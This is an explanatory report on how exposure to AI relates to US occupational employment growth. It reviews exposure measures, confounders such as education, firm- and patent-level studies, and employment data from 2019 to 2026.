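In August 2026, BLS published exposure categories based on five sources rather than a single score. Because the sources use different units, BLS converted their scores to percentile ranks, then sorted occupations into four categories. These categories are relative, like the "highly exposed" group in RAND's 2023 study, and BLS warns that they do not imply high or low exposure in absolute terms.

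Combining scores makes the result less sensitive to an odd rating in one of them, but it does not remove errors they share. All five sources treat an occupation's tasks or abilities as independent. Most cover language models and leave out AI that generates images or video. The two sources on observed use may also reflect early adopters of particular AI models more than typical workers.

### Applying recent scores to jobs in 2005

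A study of employment growth from 2005 to 2023 would ideally use a measure of how exposed each occupation was to the AI of those years. Most of these scores instead measure exposure to AI that arrived at the end of the period or later.

This timing problem is worst for scores based on AI use. Microsoft's conversations date from 2024, and the Claude records and the Bick survey are later, so none of the use they measure could have caused employment growth before 2023.

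A correlation between past employment growth and observed exposure could arise partly because growth raised the exposure score. A task needs at least 100 observations to count toward observed exposure. An occupation that has grown has more workers who might use Claude for its tasks, so all else equal, those tasks are more likely to reach the minimum.

*GPTs are GPTs* doesn't have that second problem, because its raters judged tasks without counting users. But they judged the tasks against the language models of early 2023, so their ratings fit only the last year or so of the 2005 to 2023 period. The BLS categories fit the period no better, because they combine ratings like these with scores based on use.

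The Felten score fits the period somewhat better because several of the ten areas of AI it covers, such as image recognition and translation, improved a great deal during the 2010s, and some workers used the improved tools. But the measure still gives each occupation a single score, as if exposure had been the same in 2005 as in 2021.

Patent-based scores are the best suited to measuring exposure over time, because patents have dates. In its 2023 study, RAND could calculate exposure separately for every year from 1976, although it used the same recent task descriptions for all of them.

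Every score based on current O*NET descriptions may misjudge an occupation's exposure in 2005, because its tasks may have changed since then. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues similarly object that exposure scores assume existing ways of working will continue, although major technologies often change them.

A better test would compare each year's tasks with the AI available that year. Mouchel and colleagues designed their index so that researchers can update it regularly and keep older versions for comparison. This will help future studies, but the news articles the index uses begin in January 2025, so it can't provide scores for 2005.

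## How could AI add jobs in the occupations it affects?

AI can add jobs in an occupation if it makes the occupation's output cheaper and customers buy much more of it, if it frees workers for tasks AI can't do, if it creates new tasks, or if employers that adopt AI expand. Employment in the occupation grows only if these gains outweigh the work AI takes over. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, found that the gains and losses nearly canceled out at publicly traded American companies up to 2023.

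### Cheaper output and higher demand

In the earlier example, each analyst became 25% more productive. Suppose the analysts' labor is the only cost of a report and their employers pass the whole saving on to customers. A report now takes 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8 times as much labor as before, so its price falls by 20%.

The effect on sales depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If e is 2, a 1% price cut raises sales by about 2%. If e is the same at every price, sales grow by a factor of 0.8 to the power −e. Each report needs 0.8 times as much labor, so:

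new employment ÷ old employment = 0.8 × 0.8^(−e) = 0.8^(1 − e)

Starting from 100 analysts and 1,000 reports, the results are:

| Elasticity (e) | Reports sold | Analysts needed | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,118 | 89 | −11% |
| 1 | 1,250 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 1,563 | 125 | +25% |

Elasticity varies a lot between products. A company that has to file one set of audited accounts a year won't buy more audits if they get cheaper, but it might start translating documents that it wouldn't have paid to translate at the old price.

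In this example the productivity gain costs nothing, while real employers have to pay for AI. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derived a formula for an employer whose AI takes over some tasks completely:

change in non-AI employment = exposure × [−1 + (e × p − 1) × s]

Exposure is the share of the employer's work that AI can take over, s is how much cheaper AI makes those tasks, and p is the share of any cost saving that reaches customers. The −1 is the work people lose, and the rest is the extra hiring from lower costs. Suppose AI takes over 10% of the work at 30% lower cost, customers get the full saving, and e is 3. Employment then changes by 10% × [−1 + (2 × 0.3)], or −4%. Employment would rise only if e were above about 4.3, whereas the analysts' threshold was 1.

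AI that is barely cheaper than the workers it replaces is therefore the worst case for jobs, because it takes over as much work as a very cheap system would but hardly lowers prices.

### Other tasks and new tasks

Workers who lose some tasks to AI can spend more time on the rest. How much this helps depends on how AI's effects are spread across the job. Hampole and colleagues contrast a customer service chatbot with software that files expense reports. The chatbot affects most of what an agent does, so the agent has little other work to move to. The expense software takes over one chore, so people who used to do it can spend the time on other work, which makes them more valuable to their employer.

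They measure this with two numbers for each occupation at each company. Average exposure is the share of the company's AI applications that are relevant to a typical task in the job, with important tasks counting for more. Concentration is the average squared difference between each task's exposure and that average. Suppose two jobs have four equally important tasks each. In the first, 20% of the company's AI applications are relevant to each task. In the second, 80% are relevant to one task and none to the other three. Average exposure is 20% in both jobs, but concentration is 0 in the first and (0.6² + 3 × 0.2²) ÷ 4 = 0.12 in the second.

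In their economic model, higher average exposure usually reduces employment, while more concentrated exposure increases it if the average stays the same. For example, telemarketers and sales managers have similar average exposure to AI that automates customer service, but the model predicts smaller job losses for sales managers because their exposure is more concentrated.

AI can also create tasks, such as checking its output or preparing data for it. The evidence is indirect. Acemoglu and colleagues looked at the skills that employers listed in nearly all US online job advertisements from 2010 to 2018. They counted each company's advertisements in a local labor market as one establishment, and measured its AI exposure from the occupations it was hiring for from 2010 to 2012. More exposed establishments dropped more of the skills they used to ask for and added more new ones.

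Establishments with a Felten exposure score one standard deviation higher dropped about 0.8 more skills per vacancy, compared with an average of 4.7, and added about 0.95 more, compared with an average of 6.3. Among establishments of the same company, higher exposure was no longer linked to more added skills, perhaps because the new work appears throughout a company or at its headquarters. A new skill in an advertisement also doesn't show how many people employers hired to use it.

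### Employment at companies that adopted AI

Hampole and colleagues identified companies' uses of AI from the résumés of the people who built them. Their data include about 58 million LinkedIn profiles and 14 million job postings linked to publicly traded companies. They used a language model to extract more than a million AI applications from job descriptions, then matched these to O*NET tasks with similar meanings. For example, they extracted an application for forecasting risk and fraud in lending from a JPMorgan employee's description of risk models. The closest task was preparing reports on the risk of lending money, which credit analysts do.

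The job postings from 2010 to 2023 suggest that this kind of AI replaces work. When a task's exposure was one standard deviation higher, the company's demand for related skills fell by about 2% over five years, relative to other tasks in the same job.

Hampole and colleagues measured AI's effect on employment from 2014 to 2023. This effect is harder to estimate because companies choose whether to adopt AI. Adopters tend to be large, and large companies usually grow more slowly than small ones. But good managers might both adopt AI early and expand their company for other reasons. The researchers therefore used an instrument, which is something that affects how much AI a company adopts but should not affect its growth in any other way.

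Their instrument was the universities that a company's workers in 2005 to 2009 had attended. BNY Mellon and State Street are similar banks, but BNY Mellon hired heavily from universities in Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey, and State Street from those in New England. If one bank's usual universities later produced more AI specialists, that bank could adopt AI more cheaply.

The calculation averages the share of each university's graduates who build AI at other companies, weighted by that university's share of the company's workers. If half of a company's workers came from a university where 2% of graduates build AI at other companies and half from one where 1% do, the company's predicted share of AI builders is 1.5%. The measure of an occupation's exposure uses the AI applications of all other companies, so that a company's decision to automate a job it was struggling to fill would not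 drive the result.

A one-standard-deviation increase in a company's use of AI raised its employment growth over five years by 6.8 percentage points, its sales growth by 9.7 points and its productivity growth by 7.5 points. The next table shows the effects on employment in a particular occupation at a particular company, also over five years:

| One standard deviation more of | Without the instrument | With the instrument |
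|---|---|---|
| Average exposure | −5.7% to −8.7% | −10.4% to −15.6% |
| Concentration of exposure | +1.3% to +1.9% | +7.5% to +9.1% |
| AI use by the company | +10% to +11% | about +20% |

The 20% in the bottom row is much larger than the 6.8 points for the whole company. One likely reason is that the 20% estimate holds the occupation's exposure constant, so it leaves out the jobs that the same AI replaces.

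The estimates have the same signs in both columns, but their sizes depend considerably on the method. The estimates would also be misleading if the universities that produce AI specialists help companies grow in other ways, such as by supplying better engineers. But they shrank only slightly when Hampole and colleagues dropped the 50 universities and 50 companies with the most AI workers, along with high-tech industries, and changed little when they adjusted for the predicted supply of other technical graduates. In an earlier version of the paper, Hampole and colleagues used a different instrument, based on which companies hire from one another, and found nearly the same effects of average exposure and concentration, about −14% and +8%.

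### Net effects on occupations

Hampole and colleagues then combined the three effects for each group of occupations. The figures below are percentage differences from average employment growth over five years. A plus sign under "average exposure" means a group was less exposed than average, so it lost less work to AI.

| Occupations | Average exposure | Concentration | Employers' AI use | Net effect |
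|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and financial | −9.8 | +5.9 | +1.7 | −2.2 |
| Architecture and engineering | −6.6 | +2.5 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| Management | −2.1 | +1.4 | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| Office and administrative | +3.1 | −2.5 | +0.4 | +1.0 |
| Legal | +10.9 | −6.3 | +2.9 | +7.6 |
| Food preparation and serving | +13.3 | −6.4 | −11.4 | −4.6 |

Business and financial occupations would have lost almost 10% from average exposure alone, but the other two effects offset most of the loss. Food service workers did worse even though AI could do little of their work, because their employers rarely used AI and so grew more slowly.

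The pattern is similar across pay levels. Average exposure alone would have reduced the best-paid jobs' share of total employment by about 7% over five years. But these jobs had more concentrated exposure and were more common at companies that used a lot of AI, so their share rose by about 3% overall. For the middle 60% of jobs by pay, the net effect was close to zero.

AI could have sped up employment growth in some exposed occupations before 2023, but these estimates are too small to explain a large gap. Hampole and colleagues attribute roughly 14% to 16% of the variation in employment growth between occupations to AI, and that share includes losses as well as gains.

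Their estimates also can't show whether AI raised or lowered the total number of jobs, because they compare occupations and companies with one another. If AI had cut employment by the same percentage everywhere, the results would not have changed. The main employment analysis leaves out computer and mathematical occupations, which are among the most exposed on other measures, because many of those workers build or maintain AI. The data also miss AI that companies bought without employing anyone to develop it. Small companies, which adopt less AI, are mostly absent from the data, so the effects on the whole economy may have been smaller than estimated.

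Nearly all of this AI predates ChatGPT and affected different tasks than generative AI does. Legal work, for instance, had low exposure to it, but much of that work consists of reading and writing text. Lawrence Schmidt, one of Hampole's co-authors, considers it an open question whether the pattern will continue, according to Murray's *How artificial intelligence impacts the US labor market*, an article from MIT's business school. Schmidt said generative AI may take on a wider range of tasks and leave workers fewer to move to, but it could also make everyone more productive.

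### Patents that save labor and patents that augment it

Hampole and colleagues assume that AI replaces labor in the tasks it matches. Other technologies have helped workers do their existing tasks. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these two effects in *Technology and Labor Displacement*. In the version revised in November 2025, they used GPT-4 to sort each occupation's tasks into routine and nonroutine, then compared the tasks with breakthrough patents, meaning those that differed most from earlier patents and most resembled later ones. They treated a patent as labor-saving if it resembled an occupation's routine tasks and as labor-augmenting if it resembled the nonroutine ones.

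This method classifies automated payment systems for parking garages as labor-saving for parking attendants, and a system for estimating construction costs as labor-augmenting for architects. It can also classify one patent as both. For example, it counts a process for copying DNA as labor-augmenting for biochemists but labor-saving for laboratory technicians.

Kogan and colleagues linked these patents to census data and to the earnings records of individual workers from 1981 to 2016. The table compares workers whose exposure was at the 90th percentile with those at the median:

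| Outcome | Labor-saving patents | Labor-augmenting patents |
|---|---|---|
| Total pay in the occupation and industry, after ten years | −4.6% | +9.1% |
| Employment, after ten years | −2.7% to −3.9% | higher; accounts for most of the rise in total pay |
| Average earnings, after ten years | −0.7% to −1.7% | no clear change |
| Earnings of existing workers, over five years | −2.2% to −2.9% | −1.0% to −1.7% |
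| Earnings of new entrants, relative to similar existing workers | no clear change | +2.4% to +4.1% |

Labor-augmenting technology therefore added jobs in the occupations it affected, but people already in those jobs earned slightly less than they otherwise would have, so an occupation's employment growth is a poor guide to how its existing workers are doing. Kogan and colleagues suggest that new tools require new skills, so experience with the old tools loses value. The losses were concentrated among older workers and those who earned more than others in the same occupation and industry. The top 5% of earners within an occupation and industry lost 4.6%, while the bottom half lost essentially nothing.

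They also found that workers benefited even when the patents did not match their own tasks. In industries whose exposure to breakthrough patents was one standard deviation higher, workers' earnings grew about 2.5% more over five years, after adjusting for each worker's own exposure. Productivity in those industries also rose, which fits the idea that cheaper production increases demand for labor generally.

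To check that technology caused these effects, Kogan and colleagues predicted each occupation's exposure from earlier breakthroughs in other technical fields. Most results were similar, though the drop in existing workers' earnings from labor-augmenting patents was no longer statistically significant. The patents cover technology of every kind, and the period ends before most modern AI was in use. The method also assumes that technology helps people with nonroutine tasks rather than doing the tasks for them. The employment figures support that assumption for those decades, but generative AI can do some nonroutine tasks itself, such as drafting a report or writing code.

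### Fewer vacancies without a smaller occupation

Acemoglu and colleagues found that establishments more exposed to AI cut back on hiring. Using the Felten score, they estimated that one standard deviation more exposure was associated with about 16% more vacancies for AI specialists and about 14% fewer for other workers from 2010 to 2018. The drop in non-AI vacancies was about 5% when they compared establishments within the same company. The drop appeared only after 2014, as employers began advertising many more AI jobs, which is consistent with an effect of AI.

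However, the result depends on the exposure score. It was less consistent with Webb's patent score, and there was no consistent drop with the score for suitability for machine learning. Fewer vacancies also don't necessarily mean fewer jobs. When Acemoglu and colleagues converted vacancies into employment, they estimated a drop of 7.2%, but the standard error was 4.7 points, so the true effect could have been zero.

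They found no detectable effect on employment across whole occupations with any of the three scores. Both findings can be true, because a large cut at a few workplaces can remove a tiny share of an occupation's jobs. If an occupation has 1,000,000 workers and highly exposed establishments cut 7% of the 50,000 they employ, the occupation loses 3,500 jobs, or 0.35%, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in employment. The loss is even smaller if other employers hire some of those workers.

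An effect "too small to detect" could also still be large enough to matter. On the Felten score, occupations one standard deviation more exposed grew an estimated 0.5 percentage points faster per year from 2010 to 2018, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +1.2. Over eight years, that range runs from a loss of about 1% to a gain of about 10%. The estimate compares occupations within the same narrow group, so it provides little evidence about whether office jobs as a whole grew faster than manual ones.

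Acemoglu and colleagues' explanation is that AI had reached too little of the economy to change whole occupations. They doubted that AI was creating as much work as it displaced, because exposed establishments were hiring less. Hampole and colleagues instead found sizable gains and losses that mostly offset each other. Much of the gain came from the growth of companies that adopted AI.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because Acemoglu and colleagues compared establishments by their exposure to AI, whether or not they later used it. Establishments in their data that adopted more AI also tended to increase their other hiring, though that may be partly because growing businesses are more likely to adopt AI.

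## Would the exposed occupations have grown without AI?

Many of the exposed occupations probably would have grown without AI. Professional jobs have been growing as a share of American employment since the 19th century, and much professional work scores high on recent measures of AI exposure. To show that AI caused faster growth, a researcher has to estimate how the same occupations would have grown without it. AI may have had some effect before 2023, but other causes could account for most or all of the difference in growth between more and less exposed occupations.

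### How a gap can appear when AI has no effect

A confounder is a factor linked to both exposure and employment growth, and education is an obvious candidate. Suppose employment grows by 30% in graduate occupations and 5% in other occupations, whatever their exposure to AI. Suppose also that graduate occupations account for 80% of workers in the high-exposure group and 20% in the low-exposure group.

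| Workers at the start and end | High exposure | Low exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate occupations | 800 → 1,040 | 200 → 260 |
| Other occupations | 200 → 210 | 800 → 840 |
| Total | 1,000 → 1,250 | 1,000 → 1,100 |
| Growth | 25% | 10% |

The high-exposure group grows 15 percentage points faster, although exposure has no effect. The gap disappears among graduate occupations, which grow by 30% in both groups.

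Regression makes this kind of comparison across many occupations. The simplest version is:

growth = a + b × exposure

Let exposure be 1 for high-exposure occupations and 0 for the rest, and weight each occupation by its workers at the start. Then a is 10, the growth of the low-exposure group, and b is 15, the extra growth of the high-exposure group. The next version adds a control for education:

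growth = a + b × exposure + c × graduate

Now a is 5, the growth of low-exposure occupations that don't need a degree. The coefficient c is 25, the difference between graduate and other occupations with the same exposure. And b is 0, because high- and low-exposure occupations with the same education requirement grew equally fast. The two versions of b are related:

simple b = controlled b + c × difference in graduate share = 0 + 25 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 15

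If AI had added 4 points to the growth of every high-exposure occupation, b would be 19 without controls and 4 with them.

With controls, b measures AI's effect only if the equation includes every important confounder. Controlling for an occupation's education level in 2023 would remove part of AI's effect if companies that adopt AI hire more graduates, so the 2005 level is safer. And if nearly every highly exposed occupation required a degree, there would be few low-exposure occupations with similar education to compare them with.

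### What else changed between 2005 and 2023

*Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2025) uses census and survey data to track occupations' shares of US employment from 1880 to 2024. In this table, STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and math.

| Occupations | Earlier share of jobs | Later share of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, including managers, teachers and doctors | under 10% (1880) | about 45% (2024) |
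| Blue-collar | about 40% (1880) | 20% (2010) |
| Secretaries, typists and other front-office staff | 5.8% (1990) | 2.2% (2024) |
| Billing, financial and information clerks | 2% (1990) | 1.1% (2024) |
| STEM | 6.5% (2010) | nearly 10% (2024) |
| Retail sales | 7.5% (2013) | 5.7% (2023) |

Many exposed occupations would have grown quickly even without AI, because employment has long been shifting toward professional work. But office support and sales also score high on several exposure measures, and both have shrunk. Any growth gap between exposed and other occupations is therefore the net result of large gains and large losses. From 2013 to 2023, for example, the United States gained four million managers and 3.5 million business and financial workers. Over about the same decade, it lost almost half a million secretaries and administrative assistants.

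The effects of computers and the internet are harder to separate from those of AI. About 60% of the growth in STEM's share came from computer occupations such as software developers. These occupations have high AI exposure, and some of their workers build AI, but employers also needed programmers for websites, phone apps and business software. Deming and colleagues note that investment in software and information processing equipment rose along with STEM employment. That figure covers all such investment, so it can't show how many of the jobs came from AI.

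They see more direct signs of AI in retail. Online sellers use it to recommend products, set prices and stock warehouses, and e-commerce grew from 7% of retail sales in 2015 to 15.6%. Retail sales jobs fell by about a quarter as a share of employment over the decade, but by less in number because total employment grew by 14.5%. The number of light-truck delivery drivers rose by 29%, and the number of stockers and order fillers rose from 1.8 million to more than 2.8 million. If AI contributed to these changes, it cut sales jobs and added physical ones, which would narrow the gap in job growth between exposed and other occupations. However, many shoppers would have moved online without AI.

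Some events held back the less exposed occupations, which would widen the gap even if the exposed occupations added no jobs. Competition from Chinese imports eliminated factory jobs, and the 2008–2009 recession sharply reduced employment in construction and manufacturing. Low-paid service work, such as food preparation and cleaning, stopped growing as a share of employment in the early 2010s, which Deming and colleagues attribute mainly to rising wages. Food service and personal care then lost many jobs in the pandemic and had only partly recovered by 2024.

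The choice of final year also matters because of the pandemic. Deming and colleagues measured "churn" by adding up the absolute changes in every occupational group's share of employment. A fall in sales from 10.8% to 9.1% would add 1.7 points, and a rise in business occupations from 4.4% to 5.8% would add 1.4. Churn from 2010 to 2019 was lower than in almost any decade since the 1880s, but when they extended the period to 2022, it was higher than in any decade since the 1970s. A comparison that ends in 2023 includes the changes after 2019, and Deming and colleagues could not tell whether those were a temporary response to the pandemic or an early effect of AI.

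### Does the gap predate AI?

Controls only account for measured confounders. Looking at an earlier period can reveal the influence of unmeasured ones. Suppose exposed occupations grew 15 points faster than others from 2005 to 2023, but had already grown 12 points faster over the previous 18 years. AI from the later period can't explain the earlier 12-point gap. If the causes of that gap continued at the same strength, AI could explain at most 3 of the later 15 points.

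The same test is useful when exposed occupations do badly. Brookings describes a 2026 study in which Iscenko and Millet found that job postings fell more in exposed occupations, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. They argue that rising interest rates fit the timing better.

For the 2005 to 2023 finding, the most useful long-run evidence comes from Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*. They compared employment growth in the most and least educated occupations, with each group covering a fifth of all workers. They also estimated how much of the difference came from new technology of all kinds:

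| Period | Faster growth of the most educated occupations, points a year | Part due to technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1910–1960 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| 1950–1990 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| 1980–2020 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

Occupations with more educated workers were therefore growing faster long before modern AI, and their lead has shrunk. This is evidence against AI being the main reason for their growth. It doesn't rule out an effect, because education is not the same as AI exposure, and an average for 1980 to 2020 could hide a change in the last few years.

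Schmidt and colleagues estimated the part due to technology by matching patents to tasks, as RAND's 2023 study did, but they used task descriptions for each period. Official descriptions go back only to 1939, so they had a language model search the web and list the tasks of each census occupation in every decade from 1850 to 2010, producing about 84,000 entries. The lists resembled the official ones where both exist, but the lists for earlier decades can't be checked this way.

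Employment growth over a decade was 11 to 13 percentage points lower in occupations with exposure one standard deviation above average, holding constant how concentrated the exposure was in particular tasks. Without that control, the difference was 6 to 7 points. The results were similar when exposure was predicted from earlier breakthroughs in other technical fields, which makes it less likely that inventors were simply responding to conditions in those occupations.

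Occupations more exposed to technology grew more slowly in this study because most of the technology replaced manual work. Technology favored educated and better-paid occupations largely because it replaced fewer of their tasks. It accounts for about two-thirds of the faster growth of professionals, managers and technicians relative to production, construction and transportation workers from 1980 to 2020. Many of the occupations that earlier machines spared score high on a recent measure of AI exposure. That measure could therefore predict past growth well because those machines slowed the growth of other occupations.

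The relationship was different for mental tasks, and it changed over time. From 1910 to 1970, occupations whose mental tasks were more exposed to new technology grew faster. From 1960 to 2020, they grew more slowly, probably because computers could do some of those tasks. This is evidence against the idea that technology that overlaps with mental work generally added jobs in recent decades, though most of the technology was not AI.

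### Why the trend toward educated work could reverse

Schmidt and colleagues also used their model to project that AI will lower employment growth in the most educated occupations by 0.65 percentage points a year relative to the least educated over the next decade. Relative to production, construction and transportation jobs, they project that AI will lower growth by 0.59 points for managers, 0.29 for sales workers and professionals, and 0.85 for clerical workers and technicians.

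The reversal follows mainly from an assumption about which tasks AI can do:

| Type of task | Assumed exposure to AI |
|---|---|
| Mental, requiring less than a year of training | full |
| Mental, requiring one to five years | half |
| Mental, requiring more than five years | none |
| Manual or interpersonal | none |

Mechanization favored people who worked with their minds because it replaced manual work. In the same model, AI favors people who work with their hands if it replaces mental work but not manual work. This result depends on the assumptions that AI gets 14% cheaper every year, as computers did from 1984 to 2015, and that it replaces labor about as readily as past technology did.

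Different assumptions could change the result a lot. When Schmidt and colleagues used the task ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* instead, the effect on the most educated occupations grew to −1.21 points a year. It would also grow if AI could do expert work that takes more than five years to learn. AI-controlled robots that could do manual work would have the opposite effect. The model also leaves out new tasks and assumes that AI replaces workers in the tasks it can do, so it can't test whether AI will augment them instead.

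The model predicts a reversal only in technology's contribution to the trend, so educated occupations could keep growing faster even if the projection is right. From 1980 to 2020 they led by 2.0 points a year, of which technology explains 0.9. If the other causes kept contributing 1.1 points and AI subtracted 0.65, educated occupations would still lead by about 0.45 points a year.

### Does the gap widen where employers adopt AI?

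A second test compares places or companies that adopted AI with those that did not. Suppose that in cities where many employers adopt AI, exposed occupations grow by 14% and others by 6%, while in other cities they grow by 12% and 6%. The gap is 8 points in the first group of cities and 6 in the second, so the estimated effect of AI is 2 points. Subtracting one gap from the other removes national trends in education or professional work, because they affect both groups of cities.

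The comparison is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths. A booming city might attract both AI and office jobs. Employers that adopt AI might also win customers from those that don't, so the exposed occupation would grow in one place and shrink in another.

In *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Huang (2025) looked at total employment in 722 local labor markets from 2010 to 2021. No direct figures existed for local AI adoption, so Huang estimated it from each area's mix of industries. For example, an area with 10% of its workers in an industry with 6% adoption and the rest in industries with 1% adoption would score (0.1 × 6%) + (0.9 × 1%), or 1.5%. "AI" here includes machine learning, machine vision, language processing, voice recognition and self-guided vehicles.

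To reduce the risk that local booms drove both AI adoption and hiring, Huang predicted each area's score from its industries in 1990 and from adoption rates in Europe. Huang also controlled for education and other population characteristics, industrial robots, Chinese imports, and the shares of manufacturing and routine work.

An AI score one standard deviation higher lowered the share of working-age people with jobs by about 1 percentage point, relative to other areas, and average annual wages by 2.3%. The wage estimate is less precise, and the employment estimate depends somewhat on the method. When Huang used each area's industries in 1995 instead of 1990, the employment estimate shrank by about a quarter and was significant only at the 10% level.

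Huang also applied the timing test. Employment changes from 1980 to 2010 were not significantly different in areas that later had more AI. This is reassuring, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fairly large difference in either direction.

These results don't directly contradict faster growth in exposed occupations, because Huang measured the exposure of places rather than occupations. The losses were mainly in manufacturing and low-skill services, among middle-skill workers, and in jobs outside STEM. Many of those jobs have low scores on measures of exposure to language AI. AI could therefore have widened the growth gap between occupations by reducing employment in the less exposed ones, without adding jobs in the more exposed ones.

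Local losses are also compatible with national gains. Huang's comparison, like those by Hampole and colleagues, misses any effect that is the same everywhere, such as higher spending if AI makes the country richer. Huang therefore built a model of the whole economy to estimate the national effect. In the model, each additional AI-adopting firm per thousand changed the share of people with jobs by between −0.2 and +0.15 percentage points. The effect was positive when AI cut costs a lot and negative when it saved little. With savings of 27%, it was +0.14 points. We can't tell from the local estimates alone which case is right.

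### Companies that won AI patents

Chen and Wang (2024), in *Displacement or Augmentation?*, studied occupations within companies, which bears more directly on whether exposed occupations gained jobs. They used language models to identify more than 140,000 AI inventions in US patents from 2007 to 2023 and sort them by the human abilities they imitate. They used O*NET's skill data to work out which occupations each kind of AI affected, and followed workers as they joined, left or changed jobs within publicly traded companies.

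Successful companies may both win more patents and hire more people. To separate the effect of patents on hiring from the effect of a company's success, Chen and Wang relied on differences between US patent examiners. Each specialist unit in the patent office assigns applications to examiners almost at random, and some examiners approve more than others. Two similar companies can thus end up with different numbers of patents because one had more lenient examiners.

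A company's patents for AI that engages with people, learns or creates raised its employment in the occupations exposed to that AI, while patents for AI that perceives things lowered it. The growth came partly from hiring people with skills new to the occupation and partly from hiring more people with the same skills as before. The patents that added jobs also raised the company's productivity, while those that cut jobs lowered its operating and wage costs.

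This is some of the best evidence that AI can add jobs in an exposed occupation, but it covers companies that invent AI, while most employers only buy or use it. A company can often use its own invention even after an examiner rejects the patent, so a comparison based on lenient examiners partly measures the value of keeping competitors from copying the invention. If the company takes business from competitors, the occupation may grow at that company without growing nationally.

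### The case for a real effect and the case against it

The company-level results are the best evidence that AI had some effect. Hampole and colleagues, and later Chen and Wang, found that AI increased some kinds of employment. Both studies used methods designed to rule out the explanation that growing companies simply adopt more AI.

STEM's share of employment fell between 2000 and 2012, then rose quickly, especially after 2017. A steady shift toward professional work does not explain that pattern, but growing investment in AI could explain part of it. Building AI takes programmers, engineers and data specialists, so AI could have added jobs in exposed occupations even if it didn't help the people already working in them.

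The timing test is also less decisive than it looks, because old trends don't have to continue. The lead of educated occupations shrank over the 20th century and, without AI, might have shrunk further after 2005. In that case, assuming that the lead would have held steady would understate AI's effect.

The main argument against a large effect, made by Acemoglu and colleagues, is that AI had reached too little of the economy. In the 2021 survey Huang used, even data processing and hosting, the industry that used AI most, had an average adoption rate of only 6% across the five technologies. If 10% of workers in exposed occupations had employers that used AI, and AI raised employment in those jobs by 20%, that would add 2 percentage points to the growth of exposed occupations as a whole, or less if the employers took business from competitors. To explain a gap of 15 points, as in the earlier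 example, AI would have had to raise employment in those jobs by 150%.

Large companies adopt AI more often than small ones, so the share of workers affected could be well above the share of companies. If 30% of workers were affected, the same 20% effect would add 6 points. But this assumes that AI had its full effect by 2023, even though much of the adoption came late in the period.

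## Have exposed occupations kept growing since 2023?

Exposed occupations employ more people than they did before the pandemic, but the evidence that they have kept growing since 2023 is much weaker. In yearly figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, employment in the most exposed occupations peaked in 2023 and fell slightly in 2024, while the least exposed occupations kept gaining jobs. More recent research from the Cleveland and Richmond Federal Reserve banks shows that unemployed people from exposed occupations are taking longer to find work.

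### Employment from 2019 to 2024

The Chicago figures come from Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*. They took the occupations with the highest and lowest scores on Microsoft's measure, which is based on Copilot conversations, and followed their employment in the BLS survey of employers:

| Change in employment | 38 most exposed occupations | 35 least exposed occupations |
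|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2020 | −4.2% | −9.5% |
| 2020 to 2021 | +1% | −0.9% |
| 2021 to 2022 | +5.7% | +4.1% |
| 2022 to 2023 | about +2% | +3.2% |
| 2023 to 2024 | about −0.5% | +2.4% |
| Whole period | +4.05% | −1.3% |

The most exposed occupations gained 335,800 jobs from 2019 to 2024. They grew more than the least exposed occupations because they lost fewer jobs in 2020 and recovered sooner, which probably had more to do with who could work from home than with AI. From 2022 to 2024 the least exposed occupations grew faster, though some of that was a late recovery from the pandemic. Total employment in the BLS survey rose by about 5% from 2019 to 2024, so even the most exposed occupations grew slightly less than average.

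Occupations within the group also differed widely. Employment rose 29% among personal financial advisors and 27% among market research analysts, but fell 7% among customer service representatives, 33% among proofreaders and 51% among telemarketers.

Broady and colleagues then sorted 70 of the occupations by Frey and Osborne's 2017 estimates of how easily computers could take them over. Average employment fell by 3% in the high-risk group and 6% in the moderate-risk group, and rose by 8% in the low-risk group. Occupations at risk on this older score did worse, even though those with high Microsoft scores had grown. These averages count every occupation equally. The high-risk group includes models, whose employment rose by 131%, and without them its average would be about −6%.

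The BLS survey is also slow to show a change in trend, because each year's estimates draw on three years of responses. BLS cautions against using the estimates to track occupations over time. If hiring in exposed occupations fell sharply after 2022, the 2024 figures would show only part of the drop.

The investment firm Vanguard has reported a similar result, with highly exposed occupations gaining jobs faster than others.

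### Men's and women's employment up to 2026

Nicole Smith's *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (2026), an analysis for the Pew Research Center, compares average employment from January 2023 to June 2026 with the average for 2017 to 2019, leaving out the pandemic years. The data come from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate.

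Pew scored 480 occupations by how much generative AI could do or help with their important tasks. The scores run from 0, for the least exposed occupation, to 3.5. A local news report, *Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds* (2026), lists some of them: 0.70 for construction laborers, 1.64 for bank tellers and 3.10 for software developers. Pew's model gives these estimates for the two ends of the scale:

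| Change in employment | Least exposed (score of 0) | Most exposed (score of 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Men | −4.9% | +17.8% |
| Women | −0.1% | +0.5% |
| All workers | −2.55% | +9.3% |

Each additional point of exposure was associated with 6.3% more employment growth for men and 0.2% more for women. The percentages compound, so men's employment at the top of the scale is about 1.178 times its earlier level (0.951 × 1.063^3.5).

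The results differ a lot by education. This table, with figures reported by Adkins (2026), in *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's*, shows the change in employment for each additional point of exposure:

| Education | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High school diploma or less | +8.8% | −9.5% |
| Some college | +3.6% | −6% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | +0.8% (not significant) | +0.7% (not significant) |

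Among graduates, exposure had no clear relationship with employment growth, as one would expect if exposed occupations grew mainly because they employ more graduates. Education can't explain the gains among men without degrees, but relatively few of these men work in highly exposed occupations. Many drive trucks, work in construction or move freight.

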